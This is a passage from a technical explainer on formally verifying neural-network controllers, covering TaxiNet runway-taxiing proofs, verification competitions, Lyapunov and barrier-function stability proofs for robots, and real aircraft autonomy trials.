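For the first property, they marked every cell beyond the runway's edges as a failure. They then marked any cell from which the aircraft might enter a marked cell, and repeated this step until no more cells were added. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway indefinitely. When the heading error was reasonably small, the cells at every distance from the centreline within the runway's limits were unmarked. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outwards. An aircraft in one of these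 cells probably has too little room to turn, but the method can't show whether it would actually leave the runway.

For the second property, they worked forwards from all positions on the runway with a heading error below 10°. The reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and then stopped changing, so the aircraft stays in that region from then on. Some starting positions are at the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, so a few of these aircraft may cross the edge before they return.

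This result is much stronger than a set of successful simulations. It covers every starting position in the stated range and, because the latent variables may change at every step, every sequence of images the generator can make.

The claim is fairly modest. Its 10 m limit is far looser than the 1.5 m that Boeing requires. The calculation also treats the equations of motion as exact and leaves out crosswind, tyre slip and steering delay. The network it covers takes 128 brightness values as input, whereas the industrial TaxiNet takes 360 × 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 values.

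### Images the generator cannot make

The main objection to the proof is that it covers only images the generator can produce. The training images came from one stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. In Fremont and colleagues' simulations, a larger TaxiNet failed in the dim light of early morning and at a runway crossing about 850 m beyond that stretch. The proof can't show whether the small network also fails at the crossing, because the generator wasn't trained to produce images of one.

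After seeing their first results, the researchers also restricted both of the generator's latent variables to between −0.8 and 0.8, because it often produced unrealistic artefacts when either was close to −1 or 1. They measured only a small loss of coverage. Still, anyone relying on the proof must accept their judgement that the discarded images would never occur.

One reply to the objection is to measure how well the generator covers its training images. Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can make to each of the 10,000 training images. The share of images with a close enough match is the generator's recall. The worst match had a slight error in the angle of the runway's edge line, at a position near the limit of the training range. This is good evidence that the generator reproduces its training images, but it doesn't show how well the generator would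 match images taken elsewhere or in different light.

Even under the same conditions, measurement can show only that failures are moderately rare. Suppose engineers extended the proof to all images within a certain distance of a generated one, then took 1,000 new photographs and found every one within that distance. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of images could still lie outside it. If the camera takes one picture a second and any uncovered picture might cause a failure, showing that the system meets the FAA's limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" failure would take about a billion photographs, or 300,000 hours of taxiing. Direct testing without a proof would take just as long. Assuming that any uncovered picture might cause a failure is pessimistic, since the controller can often use the next image to correct an error. A proof that the aircraft can tolerate several uncovered images in a row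 would considerably reduce the number of photographs needed.

A better generator also helps. Geng and colleagues (2025) used a deterministic world model, a network that produces exactly one image for each state. Because the model has no latent variables, the verifier has less to bound, but the proof ignores all variation between pictures taken at the same position.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reintroduces the variation, using physical quantities as latent variables where possible. In its model of a car's camera, for example, the variable is the sun's height above the horizon, from 0° to 90°. A proof over that range is easier to interpret than one over a range of −0.8 to 0.8 for an unnamed variable, which does not correspond to any particular conditions.

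For taxiing, they compared generated images with 1,002 images that they had kept out of the world models' training. The typical pixel error was 4.1% of the brightness range for Katz and colleagues' generator, 3.2% for a world model of the same size, and 3.7% for a world model less than a quarter as large. The comparison favoured Katz and colleagues' generator because its training had included the test images.

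Julian and colleagues' experiments don't show whether errors of 3% to 4% are small enough. Carefully chosen changes of 2.8% per pixel took the aircraft off the taxiway and random noise of a similar size did little harm, but a generator's errors are neither random nor chosen by an attacker. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera. They also haven't used the new generator to verify the taxiing loop, since others had already verified it with the old one.

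*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, by Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), uses a generator that needs no training. Runway markings are flat shapes with known dimensions, so the laws of perspective determine how they look from any position. The generator projects the corners of each shape onto the camera sensor, works out which pixels fall inside the shape, and combines the shapes into one black-and-white image. This makes it possible to guarantee a limit on the error of a network that estimates the camera's position, even for images that were not in its training set. The hand calculation above assumed limits of this kind, 0.5 m and 2°.

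The guarantee holds only if the marking is fully visible and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set number of pixels. Worn paint, a puddle, a hard shadow or a crossing that hides the centreline could push the difference past that limit. With the geometric generator, the guarantee depends on whether the markings are intact and in view, rather than on whether the training images were representative. This is easier to check, since an airport can inspect its paint, but many of the known failures happen when the markings are damaged or hidden.

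### Error rates in place of images

Păsăreanu and colleagues (2023) do not use the generator in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. They divide the cross-track and heading errors into a few ranges, run TaxiNet on a large set of labelled images, and count how often it mistakes each range for another. The resulting table of error rates replaces both the camera and the network. Combining the table with the steering rule and the aircraft's motion gives a model in which each state leads to the next with a known probability. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the exact chance that the modelled aircraft leaves the runway.

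The method works for a network of any size because it never examines the network's interior. It also produces a probability, which aviation rules require, rather than a yes or no. Engineers can use this kind of model to design a shield that blocks risky commands during taxiing (see "Monitors and fallback controllers during operation").

The accuracy of the probabilities depends on the images used to estimate them. If a certain error never occurs in 1,000 images, the table gives it a probability of zero, although its true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Analysts can allow for this by using a range for each probability and calculating the worst case. Even with these ranges, a table compiled from images taken in good light doesn't show how often errors occur at dusk.

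A harder problem is that a simple model of this kind treats the error at each step as independent of earlier errors. Suppose that each estimate has a 1% chance of being badly wrong and that two bad estimates in a row take the aircraft off the runway. If the errors are independent, the chance of leaving the runway within 30 steps is about 0.3%. If they come in pairs, at the same overall rate, it is more than 13%. Real errors do come in runs, for example when the sun is low, so an error table that ignores this can make the aircraft look far safer than it is. The generator-based proof avoids this problem because it allows for the worst image at every step.

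### Steering more than once a second

In Katz and colleagues' proof, the aircraft receives one steering command per second and holds it until the next. A real controller would steer more often, which normally improves control. However, in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) repeated the runway-edge proof at several steering rates and showed that more frequent commands make the proof harder.

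| Steering updates per second | Share of cells shown to be safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous, with a new method | 84% |

At 100 updates per second, the calculation becomes less precise, although the aircraft is no less safe. This is because the calculation records only which cells the aircraft may be in. In a hundredth of a second, an aircraft pointing 10° to the right drifts less than 1 cm sideways. If it started at the right-hand side of its cell, it may have crossed into the next one, and the calculation must then include every position in that cell, even the far side. In the calculation, the aircraft can therefore cross a 17 cm cell at every step, or 17 m/s sideways. Steering doesn't help, because the heading changes by only about 0.08° per step and may never leave its half-degree cell. With one update per second, the same steering command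 turns the aircraft by about 8°, or 17 cells, so rounding to whole cells matters much less.

One remedy is to round less often. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) combine the generator, TaxiNet and the equations of motion into a single network that represents one step, then chain several copies together. The verifier bounds the state at the end of the chain without rounding to whole cells in between. It also matches each estimate to its aircraft, which removes the mismatch in the hand calculation. Cai and colleagues verified the taxiing benchmark this way, but longer chains are harder to analyse.

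Their method was less successful on a second task, in which a car with a camera has to stop before an obstacle, and left 38% of the 10,000 starting cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues later decided all 10,000 with the same generator, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. They first searched each cell for a failure by simulation, then tried several kinds of proof. Working backwards from a collision settled 3,774 cells, but chaining steps together settled only three that the methods needing less computation had left open. The researchers don't yet know why. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, even though the images were only 32 × 32 grey pixels.

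ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues instead removed the time steps from the control law. In each cell, they replaced the joined network with a linear formula plus a margin of error, which standard tools can follow continuously through the equations of motion. The formula must hold everywhere the aircraft might go before the next check, so they estimated that area with random simulations, enlarged it, and enlarged it again if the calculated motion left it. This method gave the 84% in the table.

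That figure depends on the margins being wide enough, which the researchers could not confirm for most cells. They used two leading verifiers to try to prove that the network's output always stays within the margin. For about 80% of the cells, the verifiers timed out, in some cases after 12 hours, or stopped with an error. Most of the remaining cells passed, but in a few the network's output exceeded the margin by around 5%. Widening all the margins by 10% reduced the share of safe cells only slightly, to 83%, but most of the checks remained unresolved. The continuous-time result therefore strongly indicates that the controller is safe, but does not yet fully prove it.

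### The taxiing benchmark in competitions

The unresolved checks became a test problem called LinearizeNN for the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each check tests whether the joined network stays within its margin over one region of positions and latent variables.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that six of the seven tools answered all 60 questions and the seventh answered 41. All six gave the same results: the margin holds in 59 regions and is too narrow in one. Five of them proved that it holds in the 59 regions, but the sixth, SobolBox, only searches for violations, so its positive answers are not proofs. The violation means that the margin in that region needs widening, not that the aircraft would leave the runway.

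This is clear progress on a problem that two leading tools had failed to solve a year earlier. But it doesn't complete the continuous-time proof, because 60 regions are a small sample of the 16,384 cells.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark stayed in the main part of the 2026 competition, with 60 questions and an average time limit of 15 minutes per question. α,β-CROWN came first overall in both years. Vibecheck, a newcomer that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second in 2026.

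A computer proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it, and the competitions also revealed mistakes by some of these programs. Across all benchmarks in the main part of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum, two established tools, but one from α,β-CROWN and none from Vibecheck. None of the tools was penalised on the taxiing questions in 2025.

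Rounding is another source of error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and Kaulen and colleagues found cases in which the same input broke a requirement on one machine but not on another. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their results hold against every rounding error in the software they used. A mistake is much less likely when several independently written tools agree, as they did on the 59 taxiing regions. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

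## Proving that a learned controller keeps its balance

The taxiing proofs follow an aircraft forward in time from each starting position. For balance, engineers usually use a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. They check a condition at each state instead of working out the system's whole future.

A resting state is stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns. To find such a set, engineers look for a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state. V must be zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else, and it must decrease along every trajectory. Similarly, friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum until the pendulum hangs still.

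Suppose V falls at every state in the set where it is below some level c. If the system starts in this set, V can never rise to c, so the system stays in the set and ends up at rest as V keeps falling. The set therefore lies within the region of attraction, and proving this doesn't require calculating any trajectories.

V is hard to find, and no method finds it for every system, as Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperlyve*. Many researchers therefore train V as a neural network, often together with the controller. They search for states that break the conditions, add them to the training data, and train again. Even when the search finds no more such states, V could rise somewhere between the sampled states, so a verifier has to check the trained V.

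### A proof for a standing robot

The pendulum model provides a case simple enough to check by hand. Let ξ be the capture point and u the point where the foot presses on the ground, both in centimetres from the middle of the foot. The capture point then moves according to

dξ/dt = ω(ξ − u)

The point ξ moves away from the pressure point u, so the robot has to press further out than ξ to bring it back. The foot extends 12 cm from its middle in both directions, so u must stay between −12 cm and 12 cm.

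A simple rule is to press twice as far out as the capture point, u = 2ξ, until the pressure reaches the edge of the foot. With V = ξ², the rate of change is

dV/dt = 2ωξ(ξ − u)

For offsets up to 6 cm, the rate of change of V is −2ωξ², which is negative. Between 6 and 12 cm, the centre of pressure stays at the edge of the foot, but u is still larger than ξ, so V still falls. At 12 cm V stops falling, and beyond that the robot has to step. The region of attraction is therefore every offset below 12 cm.

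Suppose a neural network reproduces this rule with an error of at most 2 cm. If the capture point is 1 cm ahead, the network might press at 0 instead of 2 cm, and the capture point would drift outwards. When ξ is above 2 cm, even the network's lowest possible output, 2ξ − 2, is larger than ξ, so V falls. Near the edge, the network might press at 10 cm instead of 12, so V is sure to fall only while ξ is below 10 cm.

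The proof therefore still holds for offsets between 2 and 10 cm, so the robot is guaranteed to recover from any offset under 10 cm and settle within 2 cm of the middle. For a centre of mass 0.9 m high, the largest sudden push it provably withstands without stepping drops from just under 0.4 m/s to just under 0.33 m/s.

A steady push reduces the same margin. Pushing a 35 kg robot with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, has the same effect as moving the pressure point 2.6 cm in the wrong direction. With the network's error included, the proof holds only between 4.6 and 7.4 cm. At about 15 newtons, the two limits meet at 6 cm and the proof fails. Dang and colleagues train their robots with sustained pushes of up to 150 newtons, so a useful proof would also have to cover leaning into a push and stepping.

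### How a verifier checks the condition

A program such as α,β-CROWN checks a trained network by bounding and splitting, as in the taxiing proofs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in a tutorial, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The standing robot can illustrate the procedure, with the exact rule in place of a network.

Suppose the verifier has to show that V falls for every ξ from 3 to 9 cm, which means ξ − u must be negative. Over this range, u lies between 6 and 12 cm. From these limits alone, ξ − u could be as high as 9 − 6 = 3 cm, so the check fails. As in the taxiing example, the bound is too loose because it combines values that can't occur together, here ξ = 9 cm and u = 6 cm.

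The verifier therefore splits the range. From 6 to 9 cm, u is always 12, so ξ − u is at most −3 and the check succeeds. From 3 to 6 cm, the bound is 6 − 6 = 0, so the check fails. Splitting this part in half gives bounds of 4.5 − 6 = −1.5 in the lower half and 6 − 9 = −3 in the upper half, which completes the proof.

α,β-CROWN often needs fewer splits because it uses sloping lines as bounds instead of constants. Between 3 and 9 cm, the rule never gives less than ξ + 3, so ξ − u is at most −3 over the whole range and the verifier doesn't have to split it at all. With the network's error of 2 cm, the bound is still −1.

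In practice, the program first searches for a counterexample, then computes bounds over the whole region, and splits the region into pieces only if both steps are inconclusive. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

Li and colleagues' tutorial also gives the general form of the argument about 2 and 10 cm. If V falls fast enough wherever it lies between levels c₁ and c₂, every trajectory that starts below c₂ drops below c₁ and stays there. The small region below c₁ needs no check, which helps because a trained V is rarely exactly zero at rest. But the verifier works on a box of states, so it also has to show that the system can't leave the box while V is still below c₂.

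### What researchers have proved

MIT's *Creating and verifying stable AI-controlled systems in a rigorous and flexible way* (2024) describes an early success with α,β-CROWN by Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and their colleagues, who verified controllers for a simulated pendulum, a path-following vehicle, and a drone that hovers in two dimensions. The drone's controller used only lidar readings instead of the full state, which makes verification harder because the proof must also cover errors in what the controller infers from its sensors.

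*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) obtained much larger regions of attraction. Earlier methods trained V inside a fixed box, which limited the region's size. The two-stage method enlarges the box whenever simulated trajectories leave it on their way back to rest, and it takes training samples from both inside and outside the current region. Its second stage removes the remaining counterexamples. For a pendulum with a fairly strong motor, the region was about 40 times as large as with the 2024 method, and for one version of the vehicle it was five times as large.

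Computing time rises steeply with the number of state variables. The table also lists two results from Yarbrough and colleagues. The times for these two results include training V.

| System with a learned controller | State variables | Result | Computing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, vehicle and other small systems | 2 | Proved to return to rest | 3 to 4 seconds each | Li and colleagues |
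| Pendulum | 2 | Proved stable | 11 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Robot arm with two joints | 4 | Proved stable | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | Proved to return to rest | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | Proved never to leave a set of states | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof, only sampled runs | – | Li and colleagues |

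For the six-variable drone, the verifier checked only a thin band around the edge of the set, between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This proves that the drone can't leave the set, but not that it ever comes to hover. For two other six-variable aircraft, the researchers searched for counterexamples and found none, but had no proof.

In more than a million simulated runs from inside the estimated region, the 12-variable drone always returned to hover. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate for starts sampled in this way is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But a thorough search found states where V rises. The drone might well recover from those states too, but we can't prove it with this V.

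Yarbrough and colleagues make the check easier by using a V made of flat pieces, like a bowl built from flat panels. Their program, Hyperlyve, lists the pieces and checks each one separately. The lowest value of V on a flat piece is always at a corner, so checking the corners shows whether V is positive. The slope of V is constant on each piece, so the motion of the controlled machine is the only complicated part left in the second condition.

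For the two-jointed arm, V had 3,010 pieces. Once training had produced a valid V, Hyperlyve checked it in 143 seconds, while neither α,β-CROWN nor Vibecheck finished within an hour. The proof covers joint angles up to 22.5° from the resting position. This is progress on an important kind of system, since a robot's leg also consists of linked joints, but unlike a walking robot, the arm has a fixed base and doesn't touch anything.

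Other 2026 papers study systems of similar size. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a verified network controls a magnet that holds an iron ball in the air, a system with three state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive, so the verifier has one fewer condition to check. The paper also enlarges the proved region after training, but leaves systems with more variables to future work.

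The competition that Ladner and colleagues report on includes a six-input Lyapunov problem based on a drone. To keep the problem manageable, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network that approximates them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on the difference between the two.

### A balancing robot on two wheels

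Most of these systems exist only in simulation. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) proved stability for a model of a physical robot, Sigi, and then tested the robot itself. Sigi is 14 cm tall, stands on two wheels and falls over without active control. Its four state variables are position, speed, tilt and rate of tilt. Its motors receive at most 2 volts, so no controller can bring it upright from every tilt. The researchers designed a controller that plans ahead and allows for disturbances, but it was too slow for Sigi's small computer, so they trained a network to imitate it.

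Their proof uses a sum-of-squares method, which works because a sum of squares can't be negative. For example, 2x² − 2xy + y² is never negative because it equals x² + (x − y)². A solver looks for similar decompositions to show that V is positive and falls. Near the middle of the standing robot's foot, V falls at a rate of 2ωξ², which is already a square.

The method describes the network with polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, if a neuron outputs y = max(0, x), then its output is the only value of y that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0. The description can therefore be exact, whereas many other methods use an approximation that also covers networks other than the one being verified.

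The solver found a V that proves local stability, along with a region of attraction. In experiments, the network kept Sigi upright and outperformed a standard linear controller, both at standing still and at following commanded movements. The proof assumes a flat floor, wheels that never slip and gears without play, but Sigi's gears do have play, so only the experiments show that the real robot is close enough to the model.

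### Why a whole humanoid is still out of reach

The position, orientation and velocities of a G1's body add 12 numbers to its 58 joint angles and speeds, for a total of 70. Each set of recent commands that the policy reads adds another 29.

Halving the range of each of 70 variables once would produce about 10²¹ pieces. Sum-of-squares problems also grow quickly with the number of variables. For a polynomial of degree four, the solver works with a 15 × 15 matrix for four variables and a 2,556 × 2,556 matrix for 70, not counting the network's neurons.

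The number of variables alone doesn't determine how long a proof takes, because a good verifier doesn't have to split every variable. Yarbrough and colleagues proved in 77 seconds that a ten-variable model of an epidemic is stable, though that model has no controller. They also showed that checking a V made of flat pieces is co-NP-complete. This means that a bad state is easy to confirm once found, but every known method for proving that there are none can take exponentially long in the worst case. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes verification with many variables as an open problem for the whole field.

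Ground contact is a separate obstacle. Hyperlyve, for example, requires equations of motion that change smoothly, but a walking robot's equations change abruptly whenever a foot lands or lifts. Counting only whether each of the four corners of each foot touches the ground gives 256 combinations, and slips or a hand on a wall add more. Landing also changes the joint speeds almost instantly, so the proof has to show that V doesn't increase at that moment.

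Even in the pendulum model, the simple argument fails when the robot takes a step. In the earlier example, a push of 0.5 m/s moved the capture point about 15 cm from the middle of the foot, and by touchdown it was 24 cm away. V = ξ² therefore rises from about 230 to about 570 cm² even though the robot is recovering correctly. It drops only when the new foot lands and ξ can be measured from there. A proof for stepping therefore has to compare V from one step to the next instead of at every instant. If the foot always lands within 10 cm of the capture point, the proof for standing applies after touchdown, but that landing accuracy has to be proved first.

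The ground is also partly unknown, so a proof has to hold for every friction coefficient, slope and softness in the stated operating conditions. Each of these is another quantity the verifier must cover. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) still describes contact with the surroundings and balance without a fixed base as the central problems of humanoid control. In 2024, MIT listed humanoids, and robots that must stay stable while touching things, as future work for Yang and Dai's method.

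No 2026 result appears to change this for a whole humanoid. The closest is *ContractionPPO* (2026), which trains walking policies for legged robots and offers a guarantee based on contraction. In a contracting system, any two nearby trajectories move closer together, so a disturbed robot returns towards its planned movement. Contraction suits walking better than a proof about a resting state does, and *ContractionPPO* uses it to derive a limit on the tracking error.

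Such a guarantee requires the contraction condition to hold at every relevant state, including during contact, not only at the states that occurred in training. Checking this is no easier than checking V. In Li and colleagues' tutorial, the verifier has to check every state together with every small displacement from it. This doubles the number of inputs, so a humanoid with 70 state variables would need 140.

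The difficulty may be hard to avoid. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that makes learned policies capable also makes them hard to analyse.

### Proofs about simpler models

One way to avoid analysing all 70 variables is to prove stability for a reduced model, such as the pendulum, and treat everything it leaves out as a disturbance. In the standing example, the rule tolerates a total error of just under 6 cm in the pressure point. If the network causes 2 cm of that error, almost 4 cm is left for the combined effect of arm movements, bending joints, motor delays and outside pushes.

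The result holds for the robot only if someone can also guarantee that limit. Measuring the robot for an hour and never seeing more than 3 cm only estimates the limit, and the largest errors are likely to occur in the stumbles that matter most. A reduced-model proof is still useful because it gives engineers a number to compare their measurements with.

A weaker option is to use the Lyapunov function only in training, an approach that *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines. Like the capture-point rewards described earlier, this encourages stable behaviour but does not guarantee that the finished network will be stable.

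### Barrier functions

A barrier function h proves less than a Lyapunov function: that the system never leaves a safe set, not that it returns to rest. h is positive inside the set and zero at its edge. The condition is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive number α. Far inside the set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. A robot that sways forever without toppling would satisfy this condition.

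Barrier functions can also correct a controller while it runs. In the standing example, take h = 12 − ξ for the front edge of the foot and α = ω. The condition then becomes

u ≥ 2ξ − 12

If the capture point is 9 cm ahead, the robot has to press at least 6 cm ahead. A filter raises a policy output of 3 cm to 6 cm and leaves an output of 8 cm unchanged. If the capture point is 11 cm ahead, the minimum is 10 cm. As long as the capture point is at most 12 cm ahead, the foot can provide the minimum the filter requires, so in the model the capture point never passes the toes, whatever the policy outputs.

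This guarantee doesn't require anyone to verify the network, but it depends on an accurate model, on knowing ξ precisely, and on the robot pressing where the filter specifies. If the pressure point can be off by 2 cm, the engineers have to shrink the safe set to 10 cm.

For a whole humanoid, the hard part is finding a suitable h. At every state in the safe set, at least one permitted command must satisfy the condition, or the filter will at some point have no safe command to choose. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers already use methods of this kind on legged robots, but that methods which build the guarantee into the function scale poorly. A neural network can learn h for a more complex robot, but training enforces the condition only at sampled states, so a learned barrier function is an estimate until a verifier has checked it.

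### Learned safety values

Chen and colleagues work without a proof, which lets them use a complete robot, a Unitree G1 with 37 degrees of freedom. They calculate a safety signal from the height and orientation of the robot's body. The signal becomes positive when the robot loses its balance. The safety value of a state is the highest level the signal will ever reach from that state if the policy stays in control. If the true value is zero or less, the robot will never fall from that state.

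A network learns these values from simulated runs. Earlier methods update each state's value from the next state, so information about a fall travels back only one time step per update. λ-reachability looks ahead a random number of steps, nominally 100 on average, and takes the highest signal over those steps. It sometimes also includes the network's current estimate for the last state, to account for what happens later.

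Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal version of this calculation approaches the true safety values as the look-ahead grows. The proof doesn't cover the trained network, which learns from a finite number of short runs. The data also rest on the assumption that a robot still standing at the end of a run would not have fallen later.

The researchers tested the network on states from which the robot later lost its balance. In simulation on flat ground, it wrongly rated 0.21% of these states as safe, compared with 49% for the one-step method. When the researchers pushed the real robot, the network wrongly rated 20% as safe. In a second task, where the robot also had to avoid flying balls, this error rate was 6% in simulation and 31% on the real robot.

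A better learning method would probably not close this gap between simulation and the real robot. Chen and colleagues trained another network directly on the recorded outcomes of the simulated runs. On flat ground, it misclassified 0.09% of dangerous states in simulation but about 20% on the real robot. The likely cause is that real sensor data differ from simulated data, and Chen and colleagues suspect sensor noise.

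The estimate can still provide an early warning. On the real robot, an average of 81% of the time between the start of a run and the loss of balance still remained when the network raised its first alarm, compared with almost 100% in simulation. A robot could use such an alarm to switch to a protective fall (see "Monitors and fallback controllers during operation").

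## Trials and operating records of real aircraft and humanoids

Tests on a real machine include effects that simulators and proofs leave out, such as worn paint and play in the gears. They are also slow and expensive, so most published trials are small, and a controller with a high failure rate can still pass a few tests in a row.

### Taxi tests on a real aircraft

Nearly all the published figures on TaxiNet come from simulated images. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) trained a version for the usual Cessna and runway, using the X-Plane simulator to avoid the high cost of operating a real aircraft.

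Boeing has taxied a real aircraft with a partly learned system on at least two occasions. The first was in the opening phase of Assured Autonomy, the DARPA programme for which it developed TaxiNet. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), Boeing and its research partners tested centreline tracking and obstacle avoidance in a simulator and on a small aircraft. In the live exercise, the aircraft steered around an obstacle, and it stopped when the camera picture became noisy or blocked. DARPA doesn't name the network or report the number of runs or how far the aircraft strayed from the centreline. The tests show that such a system can work on a real aircraft, but not how often it fails. The programme's manager said that important work remained before real-world deployment.

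In 2025, a Cessna Caravan taxied back and forth on a runway at Moffett Federal Airfield in California. Boeing (2025) explains that engineers in a trailer typed in air traffic control's instructions and sent them to the aircraft, where a crew of four accepted them. The crew then either taxied by hand or switched on "auto taxi", which uses sensors to steer along the assigned route. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the system as experimental and based on machine learning. Boeing tested it as part of a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). According to Boeing's announcement of the project, the learned part of the design the two organisations are studying detects and classifies objects and markings. This is a broader task than TaxiNet's, which is to estimate two numbers.

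NASA, which hosted the tests, reports that the aircraft followed its instructions to the runway without further input from the pilot, but Boeing says the pilots were "largely hands off the controls". A pilot who takes over may have prevented a failure, so the results of a supervised trial have to include the number of takeovers as well as accidents. Neither organisation gives a count.

Other Caravans also taxi and fly by themselves. Space Daily reports that one from Xwing flew autonomously for over 500 hours in 250 flights. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise* describes daily flights around Hawaii by a Caravan whose safety pilot never had to intervene. Neither source mentions a learned taxi controller, and an aircraft can taxi with GPS and conventional software, so these flights can't count as evidence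 for a learned controller.

### Airbus's take-offs, landings and ground tests

Airbus used an airliner in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing (ATTOL) project, which began in June 2018. On 18 December 2019, a test aircraft made eight automatic take-offs at Toulouse in four and a half hours (Airbus, 2020). It used image recognition instead of the radio beams that guide today's automatic landings, and it held the runway centreline while accelerating, which is TaxiNet's task at a much higher speed.

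Airbus' *ATTOL Project Completion* (2020) reports more than 500 test flights, but about 450 of them only collected video for developing the algorithms. Six flights tested the automatic system, with five take-offs and landings each, or 30 in all. Airbus doesn't report how often the crew had to intervene. Even if they never did, the failure rate could be up to about 10% per landing, by the 3/n rule at 95% confidence.

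Video from the 450 flights can show whether a network estimates the aircraft's position correctly, but it can't test the closed loop, because the aircraft in the recording doesn't respond to the network's commands. If a network's errors would slowly steer the aircraft off the centreline, a recording of a well-flown landing won't include the off-centre images that the camera would then capture.

*How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes a network developed by Acubed, an Airbus unit. The network draws boxes around the runway and its markings, and estimates the distance to the runway and the aircraft's deviation from the approach path. Few real landings had labels, so the developers trained it on images from the X-Plane flight simulator. It also worked surprisingly well on real images. On simulated images, its distance estimates were usually within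 a few percent, but its angle estimates needed more work, because an error of 0.1° is large when the aircraft may deviate from the descent path by only 0.7° either way.

A later Airbus project, Optimate, focused on ground operations. It ended in October 2026 after three years and 500 hours on the tarmac, according to *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign* (Comoglio, 2026). Comoglio describes the operations as "AI-assisted", which does not specify how much of the steering a learned controller did.

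### Landing guidance on familiar and unfamiliar runways

The record for landing is much more detailed. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021), a report by the company Daedalean for the FAA, describes a system with some similarities to TaxiNet. A camera under the right wing of a small Cessna took six pictures a second. One network found the runway in the picture and another measured its outline, from which the system calculated the aircraft's position using ordinary geometry. The system only displayed guidance while a pilot flew the aircraft, so the trials tested the estimates but not closed-loop control.

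On 31 March 2021, with FAA staff on board, the team made 18 approaches over two flights in Florida, plus a final landing on each flight. Eleven of the approaches were to runways in the training images, and the other seven were to runways the images did not include.

The first four approaches, to the runway with the most training data, mostly went well. When the pilot turned sharply, the system lost the runway for a few seconds because the onboard computer could search the whole image only every 1.4 seconds. On the first unfamiliar runway, two of four approaches succeeded. In the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never settled on the right one. Its uncertainty estimate was very high, so it gave no guidance. Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

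All three approaches to the second unfamiliar runway went well despite severe sun glare, although the system slightly underestimated the distance and height. The error came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database, not from the network. The system uses this width to calculate distance, so if the width is 5% too small, every calculated distance is 5% too short.

The last seven approaches took place as it got dark. On the first, the system detected the runway from 1.4 nautical miles away. This detection distance shrank as the light faded but stayed above one mile. The FAA's pilots noted that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could still see. It did not engage for the final landing, but by then the flight was well outside the system's stated operating conditions, which require the sun to be more than 5° above the horizon.

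The system gave no guidance in two of the seven approaches to unfamiliar runways. With so few approaches, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 4% and 71%. Counting images instead of approaches would overstate the sample size. The several hundred images from one approach show the same runway in nearly the same light, so together they are closer to one trial than to several hundred.

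When a landing system gives no guidance, a pilot can fly the approach, but a taxi controller without a pilot would have to brake. A taxi trial would also need a more accurate measurement of the aircraft's true position. Balduzzi and colleagues compared their system with GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 m, whereas Boeing requires TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline.

### Finding an aircraft's position on a taxiway

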